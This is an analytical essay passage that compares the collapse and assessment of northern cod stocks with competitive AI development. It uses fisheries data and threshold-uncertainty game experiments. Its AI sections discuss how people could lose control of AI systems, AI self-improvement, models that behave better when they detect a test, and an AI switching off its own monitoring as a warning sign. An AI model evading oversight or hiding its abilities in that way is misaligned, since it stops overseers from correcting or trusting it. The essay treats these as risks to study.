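DFO's limit reference point is the stock level below which it considers serious harm to be occurring. A stock below the limit is in the Critical Zone, one between the limit and a second, higher line is in the Cautious Zone, and one above both is in the Healthy Zone. From 2010 to 2023, the limit for northern cod was the average spawning stock of the 1980s, the last period when the stock had produced a moderate number of young fish.

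In October 2023 DFO adopted a new model of the stock and a new limit, set at 40% of the spawning stock that would give the largest sustainable catch. It later set the upper line at 80%. In the invented stock, which gives its largest sustainable catch at 500,000 tonnes, the two lines would be at 200,000 and 400,000 tonnes. The limit is a useful warning, but whether the stock grows or shrinks from a given size depends on the catch. A stock of 350,000 tonnes would be in the Cautious Zone even while a fixed catch of 96,000 tonnes a year was driving it to collapse. A stock of 150,000 tonnes would be in the Critical Zone but would recover if boats took less than 51,000 tonnes a year.

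The new limit moved northern cod out of the Critical Zone even though the new model's estimate of the stock was slightly lower than the old model's. DFO says the change came from lowering the limit, not from finding more fish. The next two rows of the table come from DFO's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) and *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). The limits in tonnes are the spawning stock divided by the ratio DFO reports.

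| Estimate | Spawning stock (thousand tonnes) | Ratio to the limit | Limit (thousand tonnes) | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, old model and limit | 411 | 0.52 | 790 | Critical |
| 2021, new model and limit | 368 | 1.16 | 317 | Cautious |
| 2024 | 342 | 1.24 | 276 | Cautious |
| 2026 | 542 | 2.28 | 238 | Healthy |

The 2024 assessment describes the old limit as "roughly 40% higher" than the new one, but in the figures for 2021 the old limit is about two and a half times the new one. The phrase may be a slip, because the new limit is about 40% of the old.

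The limit kept falling after 2023 partly because it depends on natural mortality. It is set at 40% of the stock size that would give the largest sustainable catch, and that size shrinks when more cod die of hunger or predation. So if conditions for cod get worse, the same number of fish can look healthier compared with the limit. DFO warned about this in 2024, and in 2026 it acknowledged that the stock's apparent status had improved with each assessment by more than the growth in biomass could justify.

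Letting the limit move can make sense, because if the sea no longer holds enough capelin to support as many cod as it did in the 1980s, the stock may never return to that level. But the public can then learn less from the zone label about how much of the stock has come back. The 2026 stock would still be in the Cautious Zone under the limit adopted in 2023, at 1.7 times that limit, and still in the Critical Zone under the previous limit, at 0.7 times.

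### The return of northern cod, and a neighbour that did not return

In March 2024, DFO's scientists estimated a 62% chance that the stock would shrink by 2027 with no catch, and a 71% chance if the catch doubled. The government still lifted the moratorium that summer and authorized total removals of 21,317 tonnes for the season. Katie Schleit of the conservation group Oceans North objected in its *Northern Cod Decision Repeats Mistakes of the Past* (2024) that the decision could undo the progress the stock had made.

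Instead, the stock grew by 60%, from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026, according to DFO's latest estimates. Capelin had become more plentiful, and fewer cod were dying of natural causes. The recovery is real by these estimates, but the stock is still only about a third of what scientists in 1992 thought it had been thirty years earlier.

The margin of safety is less certain. DFO estimated that the 2026 stock was 2.3 times the limit (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.7) and had a 70% chance of being in the Healthy Zone. DFO had to leave out the data from fish tagged since 2020 because they conflicted with its other evidence.

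In June 2026 the fisheries minister, Joanne Thompson, raised the quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. DFO's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced that the stock was healthy for the first time since the 1992 moratorium. Oceana Canada (2026), another conservation group, accused DFO of overstating the recovery by shifting its benchmarks. It cited shortages of older fish and of food, and calculated that foreign allocations and recreational fishing would bring total removals above 65,000 tonnes.

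DFO's projections fall between the minister's confidence and Oceana Canada's alarm. At a catch of about 64,000 tonnes a year, they give a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, compared with 21% if nobody fished. The chance that it will be back in the Critical Zone by then is 5%. These projections assume that capelin stay near their recent level, which is hard to predict. The 2024 projections turned out to be much too pessimistic.

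The 3Ps stock, by contrast, has declined. It grew during a moratorium from 1993 to 1997, but fishing mortality jumped to 0.3 within two years of the reopening, and the stock has been in the Critical Zone since 2000. DFO's *NAFO Subdivision 3Ps Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2024* (2025) projected a spawning stock of about 33,000 tonnes for 2025, half the limit, even though boats were by then taking only 2% to 4% of the adult fish each year. It also put the chance of growth by 2026 above 95%. In November 2026, *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, 2026) reported DFO's preliminary finding that the stock was at some of its lowest levels ever, with no sign of recovery, though DFO's main survey data for the year were not available.

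Depensation may be holding the 3Ps stock down, as Perälä and colleagues argue. But the water there has also warmed, food is short, and older cod weigh over a third less than cod of the same age did in the mid-1980s. The stock grew from about 35,000 tonnes in the 1990s but stayed near 30,000 for more than a decade after 2008, which suggests that worse conditions are at least part of the reason. Boats have caught very little in recent years, yet the stock has not grown as it did during the closure in the 1990s. 3Ps is not the only stock in this state. Cod in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence remain in the Critical Zone, and DFO (2026) put a stock off southwestern Nova Scotia at 24% of its limit.

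### Whether people could undo a loss of control

The comparison between fisheries and AI racing starts from the premise that, beyond some level, the damage is severe and hard to undo. The collapse of northern cod supports a moderate version of this premise. The damage lasted more than thirty years, and the recovery came too late to restore the careers of people who lost their work in 1992. But the stock did recover enough to support a commercial fishery. In the meantime, people kept fishing for crab and shrimp, Canadians ate other fish, and a government with other sources of income paid displaced workers.

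A permanent loss of control over AI would be worse in kind than the cod collapse. Canada could close the cod fishery because the fish could not prevent it, but people who had lost control of AI systems would, by definition, be unable to correct or stop them, so they could not impose the equivalent of a moratorium. If the loss were worldwide, no unaffected government could pay for repairs. Some failures might be partial or temporary, as when a company loses control of one system and then shuts it down, and those would be more like a bad fishing season than a collapse. For AI, the premise is therefore only as strong as the case that a lasting, general loss of control could happen.

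If a danger threshold for AI exists and crossing it is permanent, people would also lose the chance to learn from crossing it. Canada let northern cod collapse twice, and after the second collapse it could still rebuild its models and rewrite its rules. Myers and colleagues could look for a common cause because they had 20 cod stocks to compare, and Perälä and colleagues could estimate a threshold for 3Ps cod because the stock had spent decades below it. Nobody could collect that kind of data about AI and then use it to set a safer limit. Researchers would have to infer the threshold from weaker systems, which might reveal as little as the early 3Ps data did. While the stock was large, those data could not show whether it had depensation.

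In AI, a danger threshold might be a fixed property of the systems, so that any system above a certain capability escapes control whatever people do. That would be like strong depensation, and the only safe policy would be to stay below the threshold. Or the threshold might depend on how fast companies go, how well they monitor their systems, and how much they let those systems do. It would then be more like the collapse point that a quota creates, which managers can lower by reducing the quota. Fudenberg and Koh assume something like this when they let safety research raise the threshold over time. The capability thresholds in AI companies' own safety policies are closer to DFO's limit, because they are estimates that the companies can revise.

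### The objection that AI has no such threshold

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that humans will suddenly lose control of AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they dispute that a more capable system must end up with more power.

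Narayanan and Kapoor break the usual argument into two steps: greater capability gives AI systems more power over the world, and that power then leads to a loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think the first step can't be stopped, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the first step. Organizations can limit what a system has access to, monitor it, and require human approval for important actions, however capable the system is.

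Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a dangerous system's faults would show before anyone gave it much power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible started breaking traffic laws or stealing, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that behaved well only during testing would be harder to catch. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect it. Their argument doesn't cover military AI.

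They consider the risk of catastrophe from AI systems that act against people's intentions speculative, in the sense that it may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. The comparison is helpful, but astronomers could measure the asteroid without bringing it any closer. Some of the most informative evidence about a danger threshold might come only from building more capable systems, just as the best evidence about 3Ps cod came from a depleted stock.

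The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will probably begin to improve itself within two to ten years. Each generation of systems would help build a better one, and the result would be capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about AI's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor think a gradual increase in automation is more likely than a single moment when AI starts improving itself.

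Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks of AI come mainly from using it, which hospitals, banks and other organizations start to do slowly and under regulation. Self-improvement would happen inside an AI company, possibly before any outside organization had tested the result. The company would have to check the result itself, and a company in a race has a reason to hurry. Their argument is therefore stronger against a loss of control that spreads through the economy than against one that begins inside an AI company.

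Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no level of capability is dangerous in itself, people could still lose control of AI systems by giving them too much power too quickly. DFO found little sign of a biological threshold in northern cod, but the stock collapsed anyway because boats were taking more fish than it could replace.

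## How a shrinking stock can look healthy

In 1987 government scientists put fishing mortality for northern cod at 0.21, just above Canada's target of 0.20. The Harris panel later found that the real rate had been at least double the target for a decade. The scientists could not count the cod, so they estimated the stock from trawlers' catch rates, research surveys and the ages of landed fish. Any of these can make a stock look larger than it is.

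### Two ways to be wrong about the margin

To tell how close a stock is to collapse, managers need to know both its collapse point and its size. For the invented stock from Schaefer's curve, a catch of 84,000 tonnes a year puts the collapse point at 300,000 tonnes. Suppose managers know this but believe the stock weighs 350,000 tonnes when it weighs 250,000. They think they have 50,000 tonnes to spare, but the stock is already shrinking.

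Now suppose they have the size right, at 350,000 tonnes, but the growth rate is 0.35 instead of 0.4. The collapse point is then 400,000 tonnes, and again the stock shrinks while they think they have 50,000 tonnes to spare. This mistake comes from threshold uncertainty, while the first was about the size of the stock. A better survey would quickly correct the first, but to correct the second, scientists would have to watch how the stock responds to fishing over several years. The managers of northern cod overestimated the stock and also did not know how small it could safely become.

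### How scientists estimate a stock

The cheapest evidence of a stock's size comes from fishing boats. If trawlers catch less cod for each hour they fish, there are probably fewer cod. This catch rate, or catch per unit effort, needs some adjustment for trawler size, season and area. But skippers go where the fish are, so even adjusted catch rates mostly reflect how dense the cod are in the best places.

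Research surveys avoid that problem. A government ship tows a net at places that scientists choose in advance, including places with few fish, and repeats the survey each year. Canada's series for northern cod began in 1978. But a ship has time for only a limited number of tows, and cold water may move the fish out of its path, so a single year's result can be far off.

Neither method gives a total in tonnes. For that, scientists reconstruct each generation from its catches and natural deaths, often working backwards one year at a time:

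N<sub>a</sub> = N<sub>a+1</sub> × e<sup>M</sup> + C<sub>a</sub> × e<sup>M/2</sup>

N<sub>a</sub> is the number of fish alive at the start of age a, C<sub>a</sub> is the number that boats catch at that age, and M is natural mortality. The formula assumes that boats take the whole year's catch in the middle of the year.

Suppose boats catch 20 million fish from one generation at each of ages five, six and seven, and M is 0.2. If 20 million fish are still alive at age eight, there must have been about 119 million at age five, and if 40 million are, there must have been about 155 million. Doubling the guess about survivors therefore raises the estimate at age five by only 31%. The guess matters less when fishing is heavier, because more of the generation ends up in the catch records.

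Catch records therefore give a much better estimate of the stock a few years ago than of the stock today, but managers need today's figure to set a quota. Scientists estimate it by calibration, choosing the number of survivors that best matches the catch rates, the survey, or both.

The choice made a large difference for northern cod. Sinclair, Gascon and colleagues (1990), in *Consistency of Some Northwest Atlantic Groundfish Stock Assessments*, calibrated the calculation with each kind of evidence separately. With catch rates alone, their estimates of fishing mortality were 40% to 70% below those from the longest run of data. With the survey alone, the estimates for 1983 to 1985 were 30% to 40% too high. For a given catch, a lower fishing mortality implies a larger stock, because the catch is a smaller share of it.

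Until 1988 the government's scientists had no firm rule for choosing between such results. Baird and colleagues explain that the scientists judged each estimate by three statistical criteria, but the same estimate almost never scored best on all three. The survey always gave the more pessimistic estimate. In several years the scientists chose a figure midway between the two because they had no grounds for trusting one more than the other.

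### Why catch rates can stay high

Fisheries scientists often relate catch rates to the stock with this formula:

I = q × B<sup>b</sup>

I is the catch rate and B is the weight of the stock. The factor q, called catchability, depends on how good the boats are at finding and catching fish. If b is 1, catch rates fall in proportion to the stock. If b is below 1, they fall more slowly than the stock, a pattern called hyperstability.

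| Share of the stock remaining | Catch rate if b = 1 | Catch rate if b = 0.5 | Catch rate if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 81% |
| 20% | 20% | 45% | 62% |
| 5% | 5% | 22% | 41% |

When b is 0.3, an 80% fall in the stock lowers catch rates by only about 38%. Managers who assumed b was 1 would think 62% of the stock was left, about three times the real figure.

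Cod are prone to this because they gather in dense groups. If a stock fills ten equally dense patches of sea and trawlers work one patch at a time, they can catch just as much per hour after eight patches disappear, provided they can find the other two.

In 1999 George Rose and David Kulka reported a more extreme effect in northern cod, which they called hyperaggregation. As the stock declined, the remaining fish packed together more tightly and catch rates went up. Murphy and Shelton (1997), in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, also found that the trawlers' catch rates rose between 1988 and 1990 while the stock was shrinking.

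A value of b below 1 cannot explain that rise by itself. As long as b is above zero and catchability, q, stays the same, fewer fish mean lower catch rates. So q must have increased, either because the fish were crowding together or because the boats had improved. Even with b at 1, catch rates stay the same if q doubles while the stock halves.

Better boats and crews may also explain part of the boom after Canada took control in 1977. Catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. The stock grew to only about two and a half times its mid-1970s low, which would have raised catch rates by about a third if b had been 0.3. Baird and colleagues think the fleet was becoming more efficient in the early years of the series. Harris suspected that scientists had underestimated the effect of new technology, especially when boats fished on spawning groups.

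### The 1989 revision

In the 1987 assessment, scientists estimated the total weight of northern cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes. The 1986 survey had found far more cod than the surveys of 1984 and 1985. A stock could not grow that much in a year, so at least one of the surveys had to be wrong.

The scientists doubted the two low surveys, from 1984 and 1985. The water near the seabed had been colder in those years than in any other survey year, which might have kept cod away from the ship. The ship had also found fewer of some flatfish, though boats hardly fished for them. These doubts made the jump in 1986 easier to accept, and the scientists let it raise their estimate.

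They were half right. By early 1989 they had two more years of data and a more objective calibration method, called ADAPT. The 1984 and 1985 surveys still looked too low, but the 1986 survey now looked much too high. This revision cut the advised catch for 1989 to 125,000 tonnes. In 1990 they estimated that the 1986 stock had been roughly 900,000 tonnes, only about 60% of their 1987 estimate. *Stock Assessment of Northern (2J3KL) Cod in 2006* (2006) gives just over 1 million tonnes for the mid-1980s, including three-year-olds.

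Fisheries scientists call it retrospective error when each new year of data lowers the estimates for earlier years. Sinclair and colleagues looked for it in seven cod and haddock stocks, including northern cod. They repeated the 1988 assessment of each stock as if it were 1987, then 1986, and so on, removing the latest year of data each time. More than 75% of the resulting estimates were higher than those from the full data.

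The error was largest for the latest year in each assessment. The middle half of those estimates ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 times the estimate made with all the data, and the extremes were 0.3 and 3.9 times. With three more years of data, half of the estimates for older fish came within 10% of the full-data estimate. In simulations, Sinclair and colleagues reproduced this upward bias by misreporting catches, or by assuming the wrong natural mortality while fishing mortality was changing.

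Northern cod had some of the smallest deviations in this test, which used ADAPT throughout. This suggests the looser methods used in 1987 caused much of that year's error. But scientists kept overestimating the stock even with ADAPT. The surveys had found many young cod hatched in 1986 and 1987, the generations that Rice expected to rebuild the stock. Those fish disappeared from the surveys between 1991 and 1993, when they were five and six years old.

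Harris's panel wrote that scientists had been "lulled by false data signals" and had been strongly committed, emotionally as well as intellectually, to the idea that Canada's strategy was working. The panel thought they might otherwise have taken inshore fishers' complaints as a reason to check the weak parts of their method.

### Whether catch rates caused the collapse

Many people took the collapse as a lesson about trusting figures from the fishing industry. Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers made the case in 1994. They estimated b for northern cod at 0.4 to 0.5, so an 80% fall in the stock would have lowered catch rates by only 47% to 55%. They argued that government scientists had badly overestimated the stock by assuming that b was 1.

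Murphy and Shelton, who worked for the department, replied that this did not test the department's method. Hutchings and Myers had plotted unadjusted catch rates from one class of trawler against the size of the whole stock. The department adjusted its catch rates for vessels, seasons and areas, and from 1990 it compared them with the number of fish at each age. When Murphy and Shelton used those figures, a straight line fitted about as well as a curve for most ages. Catch rates were a reasonable guide to the stock until 1984, then began to overstate it, with the worst errors after 1988.

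They traced the 1987 overestimate mainly to the 1986 survey, because catch rates had barely changed that year. But they blamed the overestimates of the early 1980s on how the department used catch rates. It had combined the figures from before and after 1977 into one series, although the earlier figures came mostly from foreign fleets and the later ones from Canadian trawlers.

Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, re-estimated the past stock from survey data alone. He concluded that catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years, but he found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rates and the stock was a significant factor in the collapse.

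Shelton's conclusion still allows that scientists overestimated the stock and that catch rates misled them in the last years before the closure. Murphy and Shelton were also defending their department, since they read Hutchings and Myers as accusing its scientists of bending the evidence to suit the government. But Murphy had earlier helped Baird and colleagues write the paper that criticized the use of catch rates, so loyalty doesn't fully explain the reply. Their point about 1987 is also convincing, because the most damaging figure that year came from a research ship whose crew had no stake in the size of the quota.

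They also criticized George Winters, whose warning the department had filed away in 1986. Winters was right that the official estimates were too high, but his own index showed the stock declining from 1983 to 1985, when later estimates show it growing. He had also used survey results to weight the catch rates. Murphy and Shelton objected that this meant the two indices were no longer independent, so agreement between them would have been weaker evidence.

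### Two recent estimates of the same cod

DFO's current model uses more evidence than the models of the 1980s did. According to *NCAM dashboard*, an online summary of the model, scientists use landings and surveys to estimate the number of fish. They use surveys, tagged fish and the ages of caught fish to tell fishing deaths apart from other deaths. If these sources imply different trends, the model fits them poorly.

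By 2025 the northern cod assessment had a retrospective error in the opposite direction from the one in the 1980s. *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat, 2025) reported that the model was underestimating the spawning stock and overestimating the limit reference point, so the stock looked closer to the limit than it probably was. The assessment added that these errors had not affected DFO's view of whether the stock was growing or shrinking.

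A year later DFO had very different figures for the same years:

| Year | Spawning stock, 2025 assessment (thousand tonnes) | Spawning stock, 2026 assessment (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 541 | 284 |
| 2023 | 496 | 291 |
| 2024 | 444 | 338 |
| 2025 | 524 | 449 |

The estimate of the 2022 spawning stock fell by almost half between the 2025 and 2026 assessments. The 95% confidence intervals, 433,000 to 677,000 tonnes in the first and 198,000 to 410,000 tonnes in the second, do not overlap. In the 2025 assessment the stock shrank by 18% between 2022 and 2024, but in the 2026 assessment it grew by 19% over the same period. The new figures also show that the 2022 stock could have been below the limit, which the old figures had practically ruled out.

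The biggest problem was with the tagging data. Scientists release tagged cod and use the tags that fishers report to estimate what share of the stock is being caught. If boats land 20,000 tonnes and catch 4% of the tagged fish, the stock should weigh about 500,000 tonnes. If they catch only 2%, it should weigh about a million. Reported landings rose from about 15,700 tonnes in 2024 to 28,200 in 2025, but fishers did not send in more tags. The tagging data therefore implied lower fishing mortality than the landings and surveys did.

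DFO stabilized the estimates by leaving out all tagging data since 2020, as an interim measure. It does not know why the tagging data conflict with the other evidence. Fishers may have become less likely to report tags, or scientists may have tagged too few fish in the north, where cod seem to be increasing. The surveys may also be missing cod that spend the winter near the coast or have moved north of the survey area. If the surveys are missing these cod, DFO may have left out the better evidence.

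In 1990, Sinclair and colleagues tried several ways of making successive assessments agree, but warned that the most consistent method need not be the most accurate. The 2026 figures may well be more accurate than the earlier ones. But according to the 2025 assessment, the model was producing estimates that were too low, and DFO's new estimates for the same years are lower still.

### AI measurements that could reassure falsely

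The second premise of the comparison with AI racing is that no one can locate the dangerous level in advance. The history of northern cod shows that competitors may also misjudge how far they have already gone. Fishery managers who overestimate the stock think they are safer than they are, and AI companies and governments would make the same mistake if they underestimated what AI systems can do.

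Tests of AI models could also mislead if they became too easy. METR, a research organization, describes a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2026 METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure the strongest models.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose a model with a time horizon of h hours has a chance of h/(h + t) of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and the hardest part of the test is ten eight-hour tasks. As the horizon rises from 8 to 16 hours, the expected number of successes on those ten tasks rises from 5 to 6.7. As it rises from 64 to 128 hours, the number rises only from 8.9 to 9.4, a difference that luck could easily hide. The score flattens while capability keeps doubling, much as catch rates can stay high while a stock falls. However, testers can see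 a ceiling coming, because the models are solving nearly everything, and can look for harder tasks, while the cod managers had no such warning from steady catch rates.

A score also depends on the testers. The same model may do much better with suitable software tools, clearer instructions or more time, so testers who try too little will underestimate it. If someone later finds a better way to use the model, the earlier estimate of its abilities turns out to have been too low. Fisheries have a similar problem, called retrospective error, in which scientists learn years later that the margin was smaller than they thought. Some models can also tell a test from ordinary use and may behave better during the test.

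Outsiders can usually test only the models that companies have released. A company may use a stronger model internally for months before releasing or announcing it. If capability on some measure doubled every six months, and the company waited six months to release its best model, the public would be judging the company by a model half as capable on that measure. Rivals would also be guessing how capable the company's best model is, which may change how hard they race.

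Some measurement errors make an AI system look more capable than it is. If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model may score well by recalling the answers. A model may also do well on tidy test problems but badly in an ordinary workplace, where instructions are vague and mistakes have serious consequences. A test score, whether high or middling, is therefore weak evidence about whether a system could escape control.

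### Measuring the distance from loss of control

Scientists' estimates of the northern cod stock differed by hundreds of thousands of tonnes, but they were all estimating the same thing, the weight of the stock. Researchers have not agreed on what to measure to tell how close an AI system is to loss of control. In Gan's model the danger depends on capability, speed and safety knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor would look instead at what a system has access to and how closely people supervise it. A very capable system under constant supervision might be less dangerous than a weaker one that runs unattended with a company's passwords, so even a perfect measure of capability would not be enough to tell which was closer to the danger threshold.

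Fisheries scientists cannot repeat the 1986 cod survey, but an AI company that keeps a copy of an old model can keep retesting it with better methods. Retesting would correct the estimate of what the model could do, but it would not show how close the model had come to causing a loss of control. Fisheries scientists could work out their error for 1986 from later catches of fish that had been alive that year, but AI testers have no comparable count.

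So premise 2 holds for AI, but for a different reason. Cod scientists knew the collapse point would be measured in tonnes, but they could not locate it. For AI, people have not agreed on what scale to use. This makes any danger threshold harder to find, but it is not evidence that one exists.

Companies could still watch for warning signs that don't require a common scale, such as a system switching off its own monitoring during a test. The cod fishery had such a sign in the early 1980s, when inshore catches fell, but it was ambiguous. Inshore fishers blamed the trawlers, while Murphy and Shelton attribute the decline to two small generations of cod, hatched in 1976 and 1977, and note that inshore catches rose again after 1985.

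## Why an unknown threshold makes cooperation harder

The economist Scott Barrett argues that a known threshold can turn a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, and that uncertainty about the threshold's location can reverse this. When the threshold for disaster could lie anywhere within a wide range, one competitor's restraint does little to reduce the danger. Most experiments support his argument. The exceptions depend partly on how much each competitor stands to lose, which matters a great deal for AI.

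### Barrett's argument in numbers

Barrett and Dannenberg turned the argument into a game for ten players. Each player starts with €31 and can buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1.00. Every chip pays each of the ten players €0.05, whoever bought it. If the pool ends up below a threshold, every player loses €15. Barrett and Dannenberg designed the game with climate change in mind, so the chips represent cuts in emissions, but a chip could also represent fish that a fleet leaves in the water or a delay that an AI company accepts.

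Without the threshold, the game would be a prisoners' dilemma. A cheap chip costs its buyer €0.10 and pays back only €0.05, though it pays the group as a whole €0.50.

If everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips and nine players are buying 15 each, or 135 in total, the tenth can complete the pool with ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. Those chips cost €6 altogether, avert a loss of €15 and return €0.75, so the player comes out €9.75 ahead without having to be generous. The group could still fail if each player expected the others to buy nothing, since no one can reach 150 alone. But each player ends up with €32.50 if the group succeeds and €16 if nobody buys any chips, so they only have to agree on the outcome they all prefer.

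Suppose instead that the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. The cheap chips take the group to 100 at most, so only the expensive ones can provide any real protection. Each further chip costs €1.00 and cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the usual payment, which makes the chip worth €2.00 to the ten players together. So the group should buy all 200 chips, but no player has a selfish reason to buy an expensive one.

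If the other nine buy all their chips, a tenth player who does the same ends up with €30, while one who buys only the cheap chips gets €38 on average, despite a 10% chance of disaster. If all ten reason like this, the pool stops at 100, disaster is certain, and each player ends up with €20. The cheap chips then no longer protect anyone, so each player gains by not buying those either.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss should not have this effect. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, even the smallest loss is more than the €6 a player pays for 15 chips.

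### What the students did

Barrett and Dannenberg tested these predictions on 40 groups of ten students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The instructions did not mention climate change. After five practice rounds with changing partners, each group played once for real money. The players first proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of their own chips, but neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding. Then they bought their chips, and a computerized spinning wheel determined any uncertain values.

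| Threshold | Loss per player | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided disaster, and in both failures a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised. With an unknown threshold, 16 of 20 groups bought so few chips that disaster was certain. The other four faced at least an 80% chance of disaster, and all four suffered it when the wheel was spun. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

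The students' guesses about the threshold averaged close to its expected value, so they had not misjudged the odds. Barrett's theory predicts that selfish players facing an unknown threshold would buy nothing, but these groups bought nearly 80 chips on average, and over a third of the players bought exactly ten. Their generosity was wasted, because a pool of 80 gives no protection when the threshold cannot be below 100.

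Pledges were reliable only when players had a selfish reason to keep them. With a known threshold, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but with an unknown threshold and a fixed loss, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged. Many of them had used proposals and pledges to encourage others to buy. Some proposed less than 200, the best target for the group, because they thought a lower figure would be more believable.

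The cod managers' other problem was uncertainty about the size of the shared resource, which also seems to make people greedier. Barrett and Dannenberg point to earlier experiments in which players could claim any amount from a common pool but got nothing if their combined claims exceeded it. The less certain the players were about the pool's size, the more they overestimated it and the more they claimed.

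### How narrow the range has to be

If the possible thresholds span W chips, an expensive chip within that range cuts each player's expected loss by €15/W and pays back €0.05. It is worth its price to the buyer if

15/W + 0.05 ≥ 1.00

This holds when W is no more than about 15.8. So the theory predicts that a group can cooperate when the range is narrower than 16 chips, and that it will fail when the range is wider. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five versions of the game, each with 100 students:

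| Threshold | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the pool | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 version, the six groups that did not guarantee their safety still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. When the range was 140 to 160 chips, no group avoided it. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they seem to be the same games, which leaves the 30 groups in the middle rows as the new evidence. Their results fit the theory well.

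The 16-chip limit comes from dividing the €15 loss by the €0.95 that an expensive chip costs its buyer after the usual payment, so it would rise if players had more to lose. If each player stood to lose €95, an expensive chip would be worth its price even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, and the theory would no longer predict failure. Uncertainty ruins cooperation when the range of possible thresholds is wide compared with what each player stands to lose.

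### Games with several rounds, and early warnings

The chip game lasts only one round, so players have no chance to respond if others break their promises. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) reports a ten-round game played in groups of six. Each player had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account each round. If the account was below the threshold at the end, every player lost 90% of the money they had kept.

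All ten groups reached a known threshold of €120. When the threshold could be anything from €0 to €240, only two groups in ten paid in at least €120, and the result was the same when values near €120 were the most likely. Dannenberg and colleagues also tested ambiguity, in which the players don't know the odds of each threshold. In one version, a student in another room set the odds by distributing 50 balls over a sheet of paper without knowing what the balls were for. None of the ten groups in that version reached €120.

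Selfishness cannot fully explain these failures. The possible thresholds were €20 apart, so in the versions with known odds a group could reach its best outcome without anyone gaining by paying less. But with no obvious target, the players seem to have based their payments on what the others paid. In the version with the 50 balls, the group that paid in least overall put in €6 in the first round and €26 in total, while the group that paid in most put in €14 in the first round and €118 in total. When the players did not know the odds, groups that shared the payments evenly paid in much more.

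An early warning might help by narrowing the range of possible thresholds while there is still time to act. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, who played nearly the same game in dollars. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that the range had shrunk.

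| Threshold in rounds 1–5 | Threshold in rounds 6–10 | Average total paid in | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $0 to $240 | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240 | $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240 | $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning ruled out 70% of the original range but did not help. The more precise warning significantly raised payments, but with only ten groups in each version, the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to chance.

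The 42% is mainly the result of a harder problem than the one facing groups with a known threshold, rather than another breakdown of cooperation. People in this game protect their savings by spending them, so complete safety is not worth buying. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a group seeking the highest expected earnings would pay in about $107 and have a 44% chance of avoiding disaster. The groups without a warning came close to that. In the chip game, by contrast, full cooperation would have made every group safe.

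In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online and gave each member of a five-person group 40 tokens. Some groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then warned after five of the ten rounds that it was between 145 and 155, around the top of the original range. They contributed far more after the warning, but only 36% of them reached 150. That was not significantly different from the 28% among groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start.

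The warned groups had little time left. A group that had paid in 60 tokens before the last five rounds needed 95 more to be sure of escaping, and its five players could pay in at most 100 in those rounds. Canada's government was in a similar position when its scientists revised their advice on northern cod in 1989.

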